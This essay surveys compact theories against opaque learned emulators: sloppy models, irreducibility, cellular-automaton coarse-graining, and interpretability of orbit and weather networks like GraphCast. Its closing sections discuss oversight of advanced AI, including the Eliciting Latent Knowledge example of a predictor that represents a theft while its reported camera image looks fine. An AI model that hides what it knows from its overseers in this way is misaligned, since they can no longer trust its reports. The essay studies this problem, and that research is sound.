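Many models make good predictions even though they contain dozens of parameters that nobody has measured accurately. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) explains this by showing that predictions are much more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others. Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two radioactive substances, each with a decay rate of 1. At time 1, 36.8% of the sample remains. Raising both rates to 1.1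 lowers this to 33.3%. Raising one to 1.1 and lowering the other to 0.9 changes it only to 37.0%, an effect about 19 times smaller. The sum of the rates is called a *stiff* combination because predictions are sensitive to it, and the difference is called *sloppy* because it affects them much less.

To find such combinations in larger models, Machta and colleagues use the *Fisher information matrix*. If all measurements have the same random error σ, the entry for parameters a and b is

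Σ (∂prediction/∂a)(∂prediction/∂b)/σ²

with the sum taken over all the measurements. The eigenvectors of this matrix are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue shows how strongly the predictions respond to that combination.

In models of radioactive decay, a neural network and signalling inside a cell, the eigenvalues spanned many powers of ten. A combination of parameters whose eigenvalue is ten billion times smaller than the largest has 100,000 times less effect on the predictions and would take about ten billion times as much data to measure. The lobster circuits that produced the same rhythm with very different synapses fit this pattern.

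The hopping particles and the Ising model have compact descriptions because coarse observations of them depend on only a few combinations of parameters. After one hop, all the hopping probabilities are equally easy to measure. After many hops, the observations mainly show whether particles appear or vanish, how fast they drift and how fast they spread. When Machta and colleagues observed fewer and fewer sites in an Ising model with 13 parameters, only two combinations of those parameters still had much effect on the observations. As they point out, one can't infer the shape of a water molecule from how fast particles diffuse in water, and one doesn't need to know it to predict the diffusion.

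Whether a model is sloppy depends on the observations used. Experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time may show no such hierarchy.

Sloppiness doesn't necessarily reduce the number of variables, either. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compressing a system's states from compressing its parameters. A table of identical billiard balls has few parameters, such as the balls' size and mass, but predicting one ball's path may require the position of every other ball. Machta and colleagues write that in many sciences the scale of the parts and the scale of the observations are not clearly separated. Researchers then can't simplify a model step by step as physicists do, even if most of its parameters hardly matter.

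### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

*Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) argues that many systems lack the kind of shortcut that renormalisation is used to find. Predicting a system faster than it evolves requires more sophisticated computations than the system itself performs. But some physical systems can act as general-purpose computers, and no machine we could build is likely to be fundamentally more powerful than those. In general, the only way to find out what such a system will do is to follow it step by step. Wolfram called this *computational irreducibility* and suggested that it is common in nature.

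Irreducibility differs from chaos. A forecaster cannot predict a chaotic system far ahead because small errors in the starting state grow. Wolfram points out in *A New Kind of Science* that predicting an irreducible system takes just as much computation even if we know the starting state and the rules perfectly.

One example in the 1985 paper is finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain molecule. This problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest chains, and AlphaFold's success suggests that most natural proteins are not among them. Wolfram ended the paper by acknowledging that simpler computations might answer some questions about irreducible systems.

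### Israeli and Goldenfeld's reply

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an irreducible system could become predictable after coarse-graining, since physicists rarely want every detail. They used Wolfram's own test cases, the 256 *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, which gives 2⁸ rules.

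To coarse-grain a rule, they divided the row into blocks of N cells and assigned each block a single value. They then looked for a new rule for the blocks that matches the old one exactly. For any starting row, running the old rule for N steps and then replacing the blocks with their values must give the same result as replacing the blocks first and running the new rule once.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Under this rule, a run of three or more 1s can arise only from a run that is one cell longer at each end. We can group the cells into blocks of three and give a block the value 1 only if all its cells are 1. A block then has the value 1 after three steps only if it and both its neighbours had the value 1 before. This is rule 128, one of the simplest rules. We can use it to work out at once whether a block will have the value 1 after three million steps, because that requires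 a million blocks on each side to have the value 1 at the start.

The simple rule discards almost everything else. If the row starts with random values, the chance that a given block is solid after six steps is 1 in 32,768, so the simple rule soon predicts an almost empty row. A simplified description of Rule 184, a model of cars on a one-lane road, keeps more useful information. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld counted the cars in each pair of cells and obtained a three-valued rule whose values roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

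Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. This is less than a decisive answer to Wolfram, because many of the rules were already simple and some of the successes are slight. The only elementary rule proved to be irreducible is rule 110, which can carry out any computation. Using blocks of six cells, they reduced its 64 possible blocks to 63 values. They also reduced it to a rule in which everything becomes 0, by giving a block of five cells the value 1 only if it reads 01010. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the prediction is correct but carries very little information, and they call it trivial themselves.

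Their better example is a 14-state automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which can imitate every other cellular automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to a four-state rule in which nothing ever changes. The simple rule tracks three kinds of persistent structure and ignores the more complicated activity around them. (The original design left part of the rule table blank, and the result depends on how they filled it in.)

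Coarse-graining can discard two kinds of information. Sometimes two blocks lead to the same future, so merging them loses nothing that matters later. The 63-value version of rule 110 discards only this kind of information, and it is still as complex as the original. In other cases, two blocks lead to different futures that look the same after coarse-graining. In rule 146, changing one block can alter the detailed pattern over an ever wider area without affecting which blocks are solid. Rule 146 becomes simple only because coarse-graining discards such differences.

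The reply therefore refutes the idea that an irreducible system has no predictable features, but it does not show that the predictable features are the ones people care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which coarse descriptions work and the observer can choose among those.

### Applying the criteria to the four sciences

Irreducibility is hard to prove for real systems, but the other considerations apply to all four sciences:

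| Science | Separation of scales | Known equations | Data | Averages or particulars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Partial: large weather systems change more slowly than gravity waves, but clouds and storms interact across many scales | Very good for moving air, approximate for clouds and rain | Decades of global reanalysis and millions of new observations a day | Particulars for daily forecasts, averages for seasons and climate |
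| Turbulence | None between the largest and smallest eddies | Essentially exact for simple fluids | Detailed simulations, mostly at modest Reynolds numbers, and experiments | Usually averages, such as drag |
| Protein folding | Bonds vibrate far faster than chains fold, with many motions in between | Known laws, but approximate force fields | Many structures and millions of sequences, much less on folding routes | Particulars for a structure, averages for how often each shape occurs |
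| Neurons and brains | Clear within some single cells, uncertain in circuits | Good for membrane voltage, none agreed for whole brains | Large recordings from a few animals and a complete wiring map of the fly's brain | Both, depending on the study |

Exact equations don't guarantee a short theory, since turbulence has them and is still hard to describe compactly. Short theories are easier to find for averages. Kolmogorov's law describes the energy of eddies in general, and the theory of folding times gives a rough range for chains of a given length, but neither describes a particular flow or protein. Trained networks have done best where people want specific predictions and have plenty of data, as with daily weather and protein structures. The squid axon is an exception because four equations predict the voltage of a particular spike, but the axon was unusually easy to measure.

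### No short theory, or none found yet

Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain 16 of the 256 rules: 30, 45, 106, 154 and their mirror-image or 0–1-swapped versions. They suspected that they only lacked the computing power to try larger blocks. Rule 154 behaves fairly simply, so resistance to coarse-graining is not a reliable sign of complexity.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of seven cells. Checking every possible two-valued summary of such a block would have taken about 10²⁸ years at a thousand summaries a second. Their program abandons a summary as soon as part of it fails, so it could finish the search on a laptop. It found 56 new links between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16. A larger block might still work, and they know of no general method for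 proving that none will.

Coarse-graining may succeed with larger blocks. The table of results for a block of N cells has 2³ᴺ entries, but eight bits and a short program are enough to generate it, so larger blocks have tables that are more regular for their size. In numerical experiments, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that automata with more regular tables were easier to coarse-grain, and they conjecture that almost all automata become coarse-grainable at a large enough scale. They have not proved this, and the resulting description might be as uninformative as the one for rule 110.

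The same uncertainty applies to the four sciences. Nobody has derived the measured exponents of turbulence from the Navier–Stokes equations or found a simple folding code for proteins, but neither failure proves that no short theory exists. The two-variable example with e = 1 looked hopeless until we noticed the conserved total. Lorenz's argument about small eddies is stronger negative evidence, because it gives a reason why some forecasts should fail whatever the method. But it covers only the details of the weather beyond a certain time, and only if the atmosphere's energy spectrum has the required form.

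Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data, although any program that produces the data gives an upper limit. A trained network gives a similar upper limit. GraphCast's code and 36.7 million parameters are enough to forecast the weather with a certain accuracy, but we can't tell from its size whether a much shorter description would do as well.

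## Testing trained networks for laws and physical concepts

Like the matrix fitted to the cooling rod, a trained network may contain a short description of its system that somebody has to extract. Researchers use two kinds of test to look for such descriptions in deep networks. In the first, they give the network a new task and watch how it adapts. A network with a *world model*, an internal representation of a system's state and rules that supports predictions beyond the trained task, should learn related tasks from a few examples. In the second, they search the network's internal activity for numbers that match physical quantities.

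Planetary orbits are a good test case because we have two correct descriptions of them. Johannes Kepler described them as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also applies to many problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

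### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins across 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The network predicted a planet's next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet stays where it is.

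They then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it a little further, to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then used *symbolic regression*, which searches through combinations of simple functions, to find the formula that best matched the network's predictions. They did this for five random samples of the predictions:

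| Sample | Best formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

As a control, they replaced the network with a simple program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The program copied the force from the most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search works when the predictions are good.

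The table is good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a formula search returns a result even if the predictions are mostly noise. Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance.

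The team got a similar result in an easier version, where they trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses and the search returned m₁/exp(r). They also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a list of a planet's positions with ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented. The models mostly filled in the missing values badly. Much stronger models have since come out, and the test covered only five solar systems.

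### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on a planet's state. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, which measures what kinds of rule a network tends to learn from a little data.

The simplest version uses a counter that moves along a row of five squares, starting on the first. The network receives only the moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave the counter on the second square, so a network with the right world model should treat them alike. In each trial, the researchers give every square a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of its final square, and have it label new sequences. After 100 trials, they calculate two scores, which measure how consistently the network gives the same label to sequences that end on the same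 square and how well it separates sequences that end on different squares. A perfect network scores 1 on both, and an uninformative one scores 0.

A transformer trained on this game always predicted a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older design that carries a summary of the past from one step to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, even though its top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time. For orbits, the researchers replaced the random labels with simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave different answers for orbits in similar states and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

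The networks seem to group Othello positions partly by which moves are legal next. Two boards with different pieces can allow the same moves, and the transformer was more likely to give two boards the same label when they did. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong without changing which moves were legal. This abstraction is suited to predicting the next move rather than to describing the game. A transformer can use the whole list of earlier moves at every turn, so it doesn't need to carry a complete board forward.

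A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the board. After fine-tuning to tell which player had more pieces, the transformer trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random values. The probe measures what a network tends to do with a little new data, so a high score requires more than having useful information somewhere inside the network. Researchers also have to propose a world model before they can test for it. They can use the probe to reject Newton's description of an orbit as the network's world model, but not to find the description that the network uses instead.

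### Three changes that produced a force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that three aspects of the network's setup contributed to the failure.

The first is the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts as its own random list of 768 numbers, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's coordinate from the network that Vafa's team had published. They used a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, fitted to match a known quantity as closely as possible, and got an R² (the share of the variation explained) of about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to learn from positions this imprecise. The network did predict positions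 very well, though, so it may store them in a form that a linear probe misses.

In smaller experiments on a simple wave, the map improved with more data and fewer bins. The unexplained share fell roughly as the 1.15 power of the amount of data and rose as the 1.33 power of the number of bins. By that formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

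Giving the network the coordinates directly avoids the problem but leads to the second one, instability. Small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect input. GraphCast is trained on its own forecasts for the same reason. With the right amount of noise, direct coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size tested. Without noise, they could do worse than bins on large datasets, which may be why Vafa's team had preferred bins.

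Even with both changes, a network that saw 100 past positions did not represent the force precisely. It represented the ellipse instead. The third change was to shorten its view of the past. These are the R² values for the best linear probes:

| Positions the network sees | Gravitational force | Size, shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

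If a network accurately predicts a planet's next position from only the last two, it will almost inevitably contain something close to the force. Without a force, the next position would be twice the present position minus the previous one. Suppose a planet circles the Sun at a distance of 1, in units where gravity accelerates it by 1, and we record its position every 0.2 time units. It moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). In a straight line it would go on to (1.020, 0.199), but its true next position is (0.980, 0.199). The difference is 0.040 towards the Sun, which is the acceleration multiplied by 0.2². The network has to work out this correction from the two positions. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

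Liu and colleagues call their changes minimal because they did not build in the law of gravity. But they tried a history of two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need no more than that, a hint that someone studying an unknown system would not have. Their task was also easier than the original because every planet circled the same Sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas the masses in Vafa's systems varied. They looked for the force with probes instead of repeating the fine-tuning test, so they have not shown that their network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

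A probe score of 0.9 counts as a failure in this table, because a network can contain a fair approximation to a quantity without using it.

The network with the long history made better predictions because it could average out noise over many past positions. Choosing a network by its accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore favour Kepler's description over Newton's. Kepler's description is also compact and readable, but it applies only to a planet orbiting a single sun. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would predict better in situations far from its training data.

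### Reading GraphCast with a sparse autoencoder

Nobody has a single formula to look for in a weather model. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, therefore used a sparse autoencoder, which finds candidate concepts without being given any. They applied it to the 512 numbers that GraphCast keeps at each point of its internal mesh. A single one of these numbers may respond to several unrelated things, so the method looks for combinations:

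v ≈ b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆, with at most 32 of the α's different from zero

Here v is the list of 512 numbers at one mesh point and b is a constant list. Each w is a fixed pattern of 512 numbers, called a feature, and its α measures how strongly that feature is present. The program scores all 4,096 features, keeps the 32 with the highest scores and adds up their patterns. Training adjusts the patterns until the sum comes close to v. MacMillan and Ouellette did this for the eighth of GraphCast's 16 rounds of message passing, using about 40 years of weather.

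They then compared the features with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. They scored each feature by F1, which is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48, while the best of the original 512 numbers scored 0.01. If misses and false alarms were equally common, a score of 0.48 would mean that the feature was active at 48% of the cyclone points and that 48% of the points where it was active were in cyclones. The feature is far from a perfect detector, but only about one mesh point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone. It also followed storms in every major ocean basin.

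Results were weaker for other kinds of weather. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, one of the original numbers already scored 0.30, so the dictionary helped much less. For blocking, in which a high-pressure system stays in place and diverts other weather, no feature scored above 0.1. GraphCast may represent blocking in a way this method misses, or may have no separate representation of it.

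MacMillan and Ouellette also found two features that rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast receives no information about ice, so they think it may infer the ice from other conditions. However, they point out that they have shown only a correlation. Many things in the atmosphere follow a yearly cycle, so a stronger test would be to check whether the features also follow the ice in unusual years.

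The analysis was repeated on a copy of GraphCast with random weights to see how much of this comes from training. The copy's features also had daily and yearly cycles, because the input weather data have them, so a regular cycle isn't evidence that GraphCast learned anything. The random network's most active features mainly marked particular regions, while the trained network's looked much more like weather patterns. This comparison was made by eye, so it doesn't provide a baseline for each feature.

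Some features of the trained network had little to do with weather. They were active at certain points of GraphCast's mesh, which is designed so that some points have more and longer connections than others. The faint mesh patterns in WeatherNext's forecasts suggest that a network's design can also leave traces in its output.

### Changing a storm from the inside

To test whether a feature that matches cyclones also affects the forecast, MacMillan and Ouellette changed feature 3243 during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida starting on 28 August 2021. At each of the 40 steps, they raised or lowered the feature by 5%, 10% or 50% and left the rest of that round's activity unchanged. Raising it made the storm stronger, and lowering it made the storm weaker. A 50% increase produced runaway growth that no real storm would show. With the other changes, the storm kept roughly its usual path and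 faded after reaching land. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

They also checked whether the altered storms kept the balance between pressure and circling wind, which FourCastNet had failed to reproduce near the centre of cyclones. After moderate changes to the feature, wind and pressure had changed together, so the storms still satisfied this balance closely.

This experiment is the best evidence so far for a physical concept inside a weather network. It shows that the feature has a causal effect on storm strength, which correlation alone could not establish. But GraphCast runs eight more rounds after the one that MacMillan and Ouellette changed, and these may turn many kinds of disturbance into a realistic storm. The preserved balance may therefore come from these later rounds rather than from the feature, as they acknowledge. Changing the feature also doesn't show how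 much GraphCast normally relies on it to forecast a storm.

### Other dictionaries and other methods

A sparse autoencoder starts from random values, so two training runs on the same activity can produce different dictionaries. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by training five dictionaries for each of GraphCast's 16 rounds and comparing them with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019.

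At the eighth round, each of the five dictionaries had a different top cyclone feature, and the typical F1 scores of these features ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. The top feature scored far above the next one in one dictionary but barely above it in another. Which feature counts as "the cyclone feature" therefore depends partly on the training run.

The broader arrangement was more stable, since every dictionary had several features that carried information about a cyclone's position, and some of these also matched the pattern of low pressure around it. The team measured how widely such information is spread using an effective number of features, which is 1 if a single feature has all the weight and 10 if ten features share it equally. In the main dictionary, the effective number was 18.5 for position and 59.5 for the pressure pattern, but only 4.4 for the overlap between them.

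Liu, Li and colleagues present this arrangement as a more reproducible target than any single feature, but the evidence is somewhat loose. Among the four leading features of each dictionary, the effective number of features for the pressure pattern ranged from 1.2 to 2.9, out of a possible range of only 1 to 4. The researchers also cannot tell whether the arrangement comes from GraphCast, the dictionaries or cyclones themselves, in which position and low pressure naturally go together.

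The leading feature matches the cyclone's present position best in GraphCast's early rounds, but from about the eighth round on, it better matches the position six hours later, which is the time GraphCast is forecasting.

The design of the dictionary also affects what researchers find. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) applied two kinds of dictionary to a smaller weather network called SONNY. The first used the same fixed cutoff for every feature, and the second learned a separate response curve for each. The second dictionary had a feature for heatwaves over western Europe, which was most active on 27 June 2019, during a record heatwave. The closest match in the first dictionary was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Both dictionaries had a feature within 3 degrees of the centre of Typhoon Mangkhut. The typhoon feature is better supported as a finding about SONNY because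 it doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary.

People's choices can influence the result even more directly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) describe a program that lets the user pick a region with a known weather pattern and look for the combinations of GraphCast's internal numbers that vary most there. Starting from a region of Africa with a sharp contrast in moisture, they found a combination that resembles a world map of humidity. But humidity is one of GraphCast's inputs, so finding it inside the network reveals little about what the network has learned. They present the tool as a source of hypotheses rather than a test.

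### Decoding an unfinished forecast

Researchers can also study a network without choosing a concept to look for, by turning its internal activity back into weather maps. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) did this for GraphCast and two transformers, Aurora and ArchesWeather. They stopped each network partway through its calculation, applied a linear conversion to the unfinished result, and sent it to the part of the network that normally produces the forecast. They had to train a separate conversion for each depth because the networks represent intermediate results differently at different depths.

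GraphCast produced a fair forecast even with all 16 rounds of message passing removed. For most variables, its squared error was 30–70% of that of a forecast of no change. Without these rounds, distant points cannot exchange information, but the network's input still includes two recent weather states, from which it can estimate how large waves are moving. Later rounds refine the forecast. In one example, the first rounds changed the height of the 500 hPa surface by up to about 30 metres over wide areas, while late rounds made finer changes of up to about 4 metres. The other two networks also worked from large patterns to small ones.

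Beylich and colleagues found that large-scale winds and pressures stayed close to balance throughout, while smaller patterns became more balanced with each round. Richardson's starting data lacked this kind of balance. The findings suggest that all three networks have learned a real regularity of the atmosphere, though not necessarily the equations that produce it.

Part of the progress from large features to small ones may come from the method. The team trained each conversion to match the network's final result with the smallest squared error. This favours a smooth average wherever the details are still uncertain, as it does in GraphCast's own forecasts. Because each conversion is trained to reproduce the finished forecast, the method is also poorly suited to finding out whether a network steps through intermediate times as a simulation does.

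Because of these similarities, Beylich and colleagues suggest that the networks may share an underlying representation of the atmosphere's dynamics. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) warns against relying on such comparisons alone, since two networks' encodings can resemble each other without agreeing with the physics. All three networks also trained on ERA5, so they could share its errors.

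### From a feature to a law

A feature describes part of a system's present state, while a law describes how that state will change. In the cooling rod, the single arch is like a feature, and the rate at which it decays is the law. Researchers have found candidate features in GraphCast, as they have in protein networks, but nobody has yet extracted a rule that connects them.

A readable law of storm growth would predict the cyclone feature's next value from a few other features, and it would have to work for storms that were not used to find it. MacMillan and Ouellette see their steering experiment as a first step towards tracing such connections between features. With 4,096 features in each round, there are nearly 17 million possible links to search between one round and the next, even at a single mesh point. GraphCast also stores information on the lines between mesh points, and their dictionary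 does not include that information. If thousands of weak links turned out to matter, a complete account of them would be too complicated to use as a theory.

The search also depends on concepts that people already have. The orbit tests checked for Newton's state and force, and the cyclone tests relied on human labels. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature without labels, but someone still has to recognise what it represents. Beylich and colleagues suggest that weather networks may interpolate between past cases, solve the known equations implicitly, or use a new representation of the physics. A compact but unfamiliar variable could easily look like an uninterpretable feature, so failing to find known concepts does not prove that a network merely interpolates.

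As a partial remedy, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues propose a program that searches a network's activity for simple relationships and writes them as formulas. Symbolic regression already does this for a few chosen variables. In a large network, the program would also have to find the variables, and researchers would need to test the formulas on cases outside the training data.

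## What the four histories imply for advanced AI

A very capable AI system could predict and plan using concepts that people can understand, such as the force on a planet or the charge on a residue. It could also emulate the world opaquely, as large trained networks mostly seem to do now. Or it could combine the two, for instance by writing a readable program but relying on an opaque network to decide which program to write. Anyone who oversees the system also needs to know whether its explanation of an answer matches the computation that produced it.

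The cooling rod shows why that last question is separate. Suppose someone asks a system for the height of the arch at time 0.1. The theory gives 0.373 and the fitted matrix gives 0.374. If the system answers 0.37 and cites the decay rate π², its explanation is correct physics, but it would have given the same answer using the matrix.

### Sutton, Winsberg and the case for opacity

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. Researchers keep building in what they know because it helps during a typical project. Over a slightly longer period, computers become much cheaper, and the built-in knowledge stops helping or gets in the way. For example, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on searching huge numbers of positions. Sutton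 thinks that the contents of minds are too complex to write down by hand, and that researchers should therefore build in only the methods for discovering them.

Weather forecasting partly fits this account. Charney's simplified equations gave way to fuller ones once computers could handle them, and trained networks have since overtaken the fuller equations on most forecast scores. AlphaFold 3 also dropped much of the geometry that people had built into AlphaFold 2. But these systems still contain human knowledge, as Brooks (2019) argued in *A Better Lesson* six days after Sutton's essay. He gave the example of image-labelling networks, which are designed to apply the same filters everywhere in a picture because an object can appear anywhere. Learning this from examples would take far more computation. GraphCast's designers similarly used the same small networks all over the globe.

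Sutton's argument is also about what people put into a system before training, not about how opaque its contents are afterwards. A network can learn a readable concept that nobody gave it, as one of the orbit networks did with the gravitational force. If Sutton is right, people won't write an advanced system's concepts by hand, but they might still be able to read the ones it learns.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* that whether simple laws are available depends on the subject. Newton could derive the orbits of the planets, the path of a ball and the tides from four equations, and scientists came to treat this kind of simplicity as a guide to truth. Winsberg argues that protein folding has no such laws, because a protein's overall shape depends on many atomic interactions that operate at about the same scale and all matter at once.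 AlphaFold predicts structures anyway, so he sees no reason to insist that traditional theory must work everywhere.

He is right that AlphaFold succeeded without a short theory of folding. But a lack of separate scales doesn't rule out such a theory, since critical magnets and turbulence also lack them and still have short laws. There are short theories of other aspects of protein folding, such as roughly how long it takes, but nobody has found a short rule that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence.

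Du's *The Scientist and the Simulator* makes a similar distinction between physics and biology. Temperature and pressure are enough to predict how a gas behaves, but a human cell contains roughly 10 billion protein molecules, and it matters which ones they are. Du adds that in the famous successes of learned prediction "the theory came first". GraphCast learned from decades of physics-based modelling, and GNoME, a network that proposes new crystals, checks its proposals with an approximate form of quantum mechanics. Opaque emulators have so far done best where people already had readable models to generate or check the data.

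### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on making AI systems pursue what people intend, expects more agreement between human and machine concepts. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he claims that most physical systems have a summary, much smaller than the system itself, that contains all the information relevant far away. He also claims that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of mind, including trained networks, would arrive at roughly the same ones.

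Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a result that supports part of this, in *Natural Latents* (2025). Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin, which land heads 40% and 60% of the time. We flip one coin 1,000 times and divide the flips into two halves. Once we know which kind of coin it is, seeing one half doesn't help us predict the other. We can also identify the kind from either half alone, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of error. A variable with both properties, such as the kind of coin here, is called a *natural latent*.

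Suppose another observer explains the flips with a different hidden variable, M, which also makes the two halves independent. For simplicity, assume that each half identifies the kind of coin with certainty. Once M is known, the kind of coin read from one half must be independent of the kind read from the other. But the two readings always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. M therefore determines the kind of coin. Wentworth and Lorell show that a version of this holds when the conditions are only approximately true, as long as both observers make the same predictions.

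The height of the arch late in the rod's cooling is nearly a natural latent. If the thermometers have small independent errors, we can work out the height from the readings on either half of the rod, and once we know it, the two sets of readings are almost independent. Any good model of those readings must therefore contain the height in some form, though not necessarily one that people can read, just as the fitted matrix contained the decay rate without listing it. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that have no such variable, and it doesn't show that human concepts are natural latents.

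In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the theorems of the time did not establish Wentworth's main claims and that there was very little experimental evidence. Some evidence has appeared since: three protein networks each have a direction that separates positive from negative residues, as the hypothesis predicts. The orbit tests are less favourable. A network given a long record of past positions represented the ellipse, while one given a short record represented the force. Both are compact human concepts, and the network's design determined which one it learned. So even if advanced systems use natural summaries, people may have to work out which one a particular system is using.

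### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues similarly suggest that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one statistical model of the world. They argue that a network that has to do more tasks has fewer solutions available, and that larger networks are more likely to find a shared one. This resembles the case of the rod's snapshots, where more varied data left fewer matrices that fit.

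To test this, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision networks and the matching captions to language models. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, which the researchers used to find the ten pictures nearest to a given picture and the ten captions nearest to its caption. The score is the share of these neighbours that match. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision networks, but the best score was only about 0.16, on a scale where chance gives about 0.01 and perfect agreement gives 1. The researchers left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

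More recent work has weakened the evidence for convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real relationship. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry, though networks still agreed to some extent about which items are neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the neighbour test with millions of items instead of about a thousand, and agreement fell substantially. In a set of a thousand random pictures, networks may agree simply because a dog's nearest neighbours are the other dogs. A set of millions contains thousands of dogs, and networks differ on which of them are nearest.

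*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), by Sathya Edamadaka, Soojung Yang and colleagues, is more relevant to this history because it compared nearly sixty scientific networks, for molecules, materials and proteins. On inputs like those in their training data, the more accurate networks had more similar representations. On very different structures, nearly all of them produced representations that contained little information. Convergence was therefore weakest as a guide in unprecedented conditions, where people would most want to rely on it. Networks can also converge on a representation that nobody can read, or share an error because they trained on the same data.

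### Holding a concept and reporting it

Even if a network contains the right concept, training it to answer questions may not make it report what it contains. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), using the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor takes a plan for the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show afterwards. People pick a plan for which the predicted picture still shows the diamond. But a thief could put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the picture correctly, the predictor may have to represent the theft, even though the picture looks fine.

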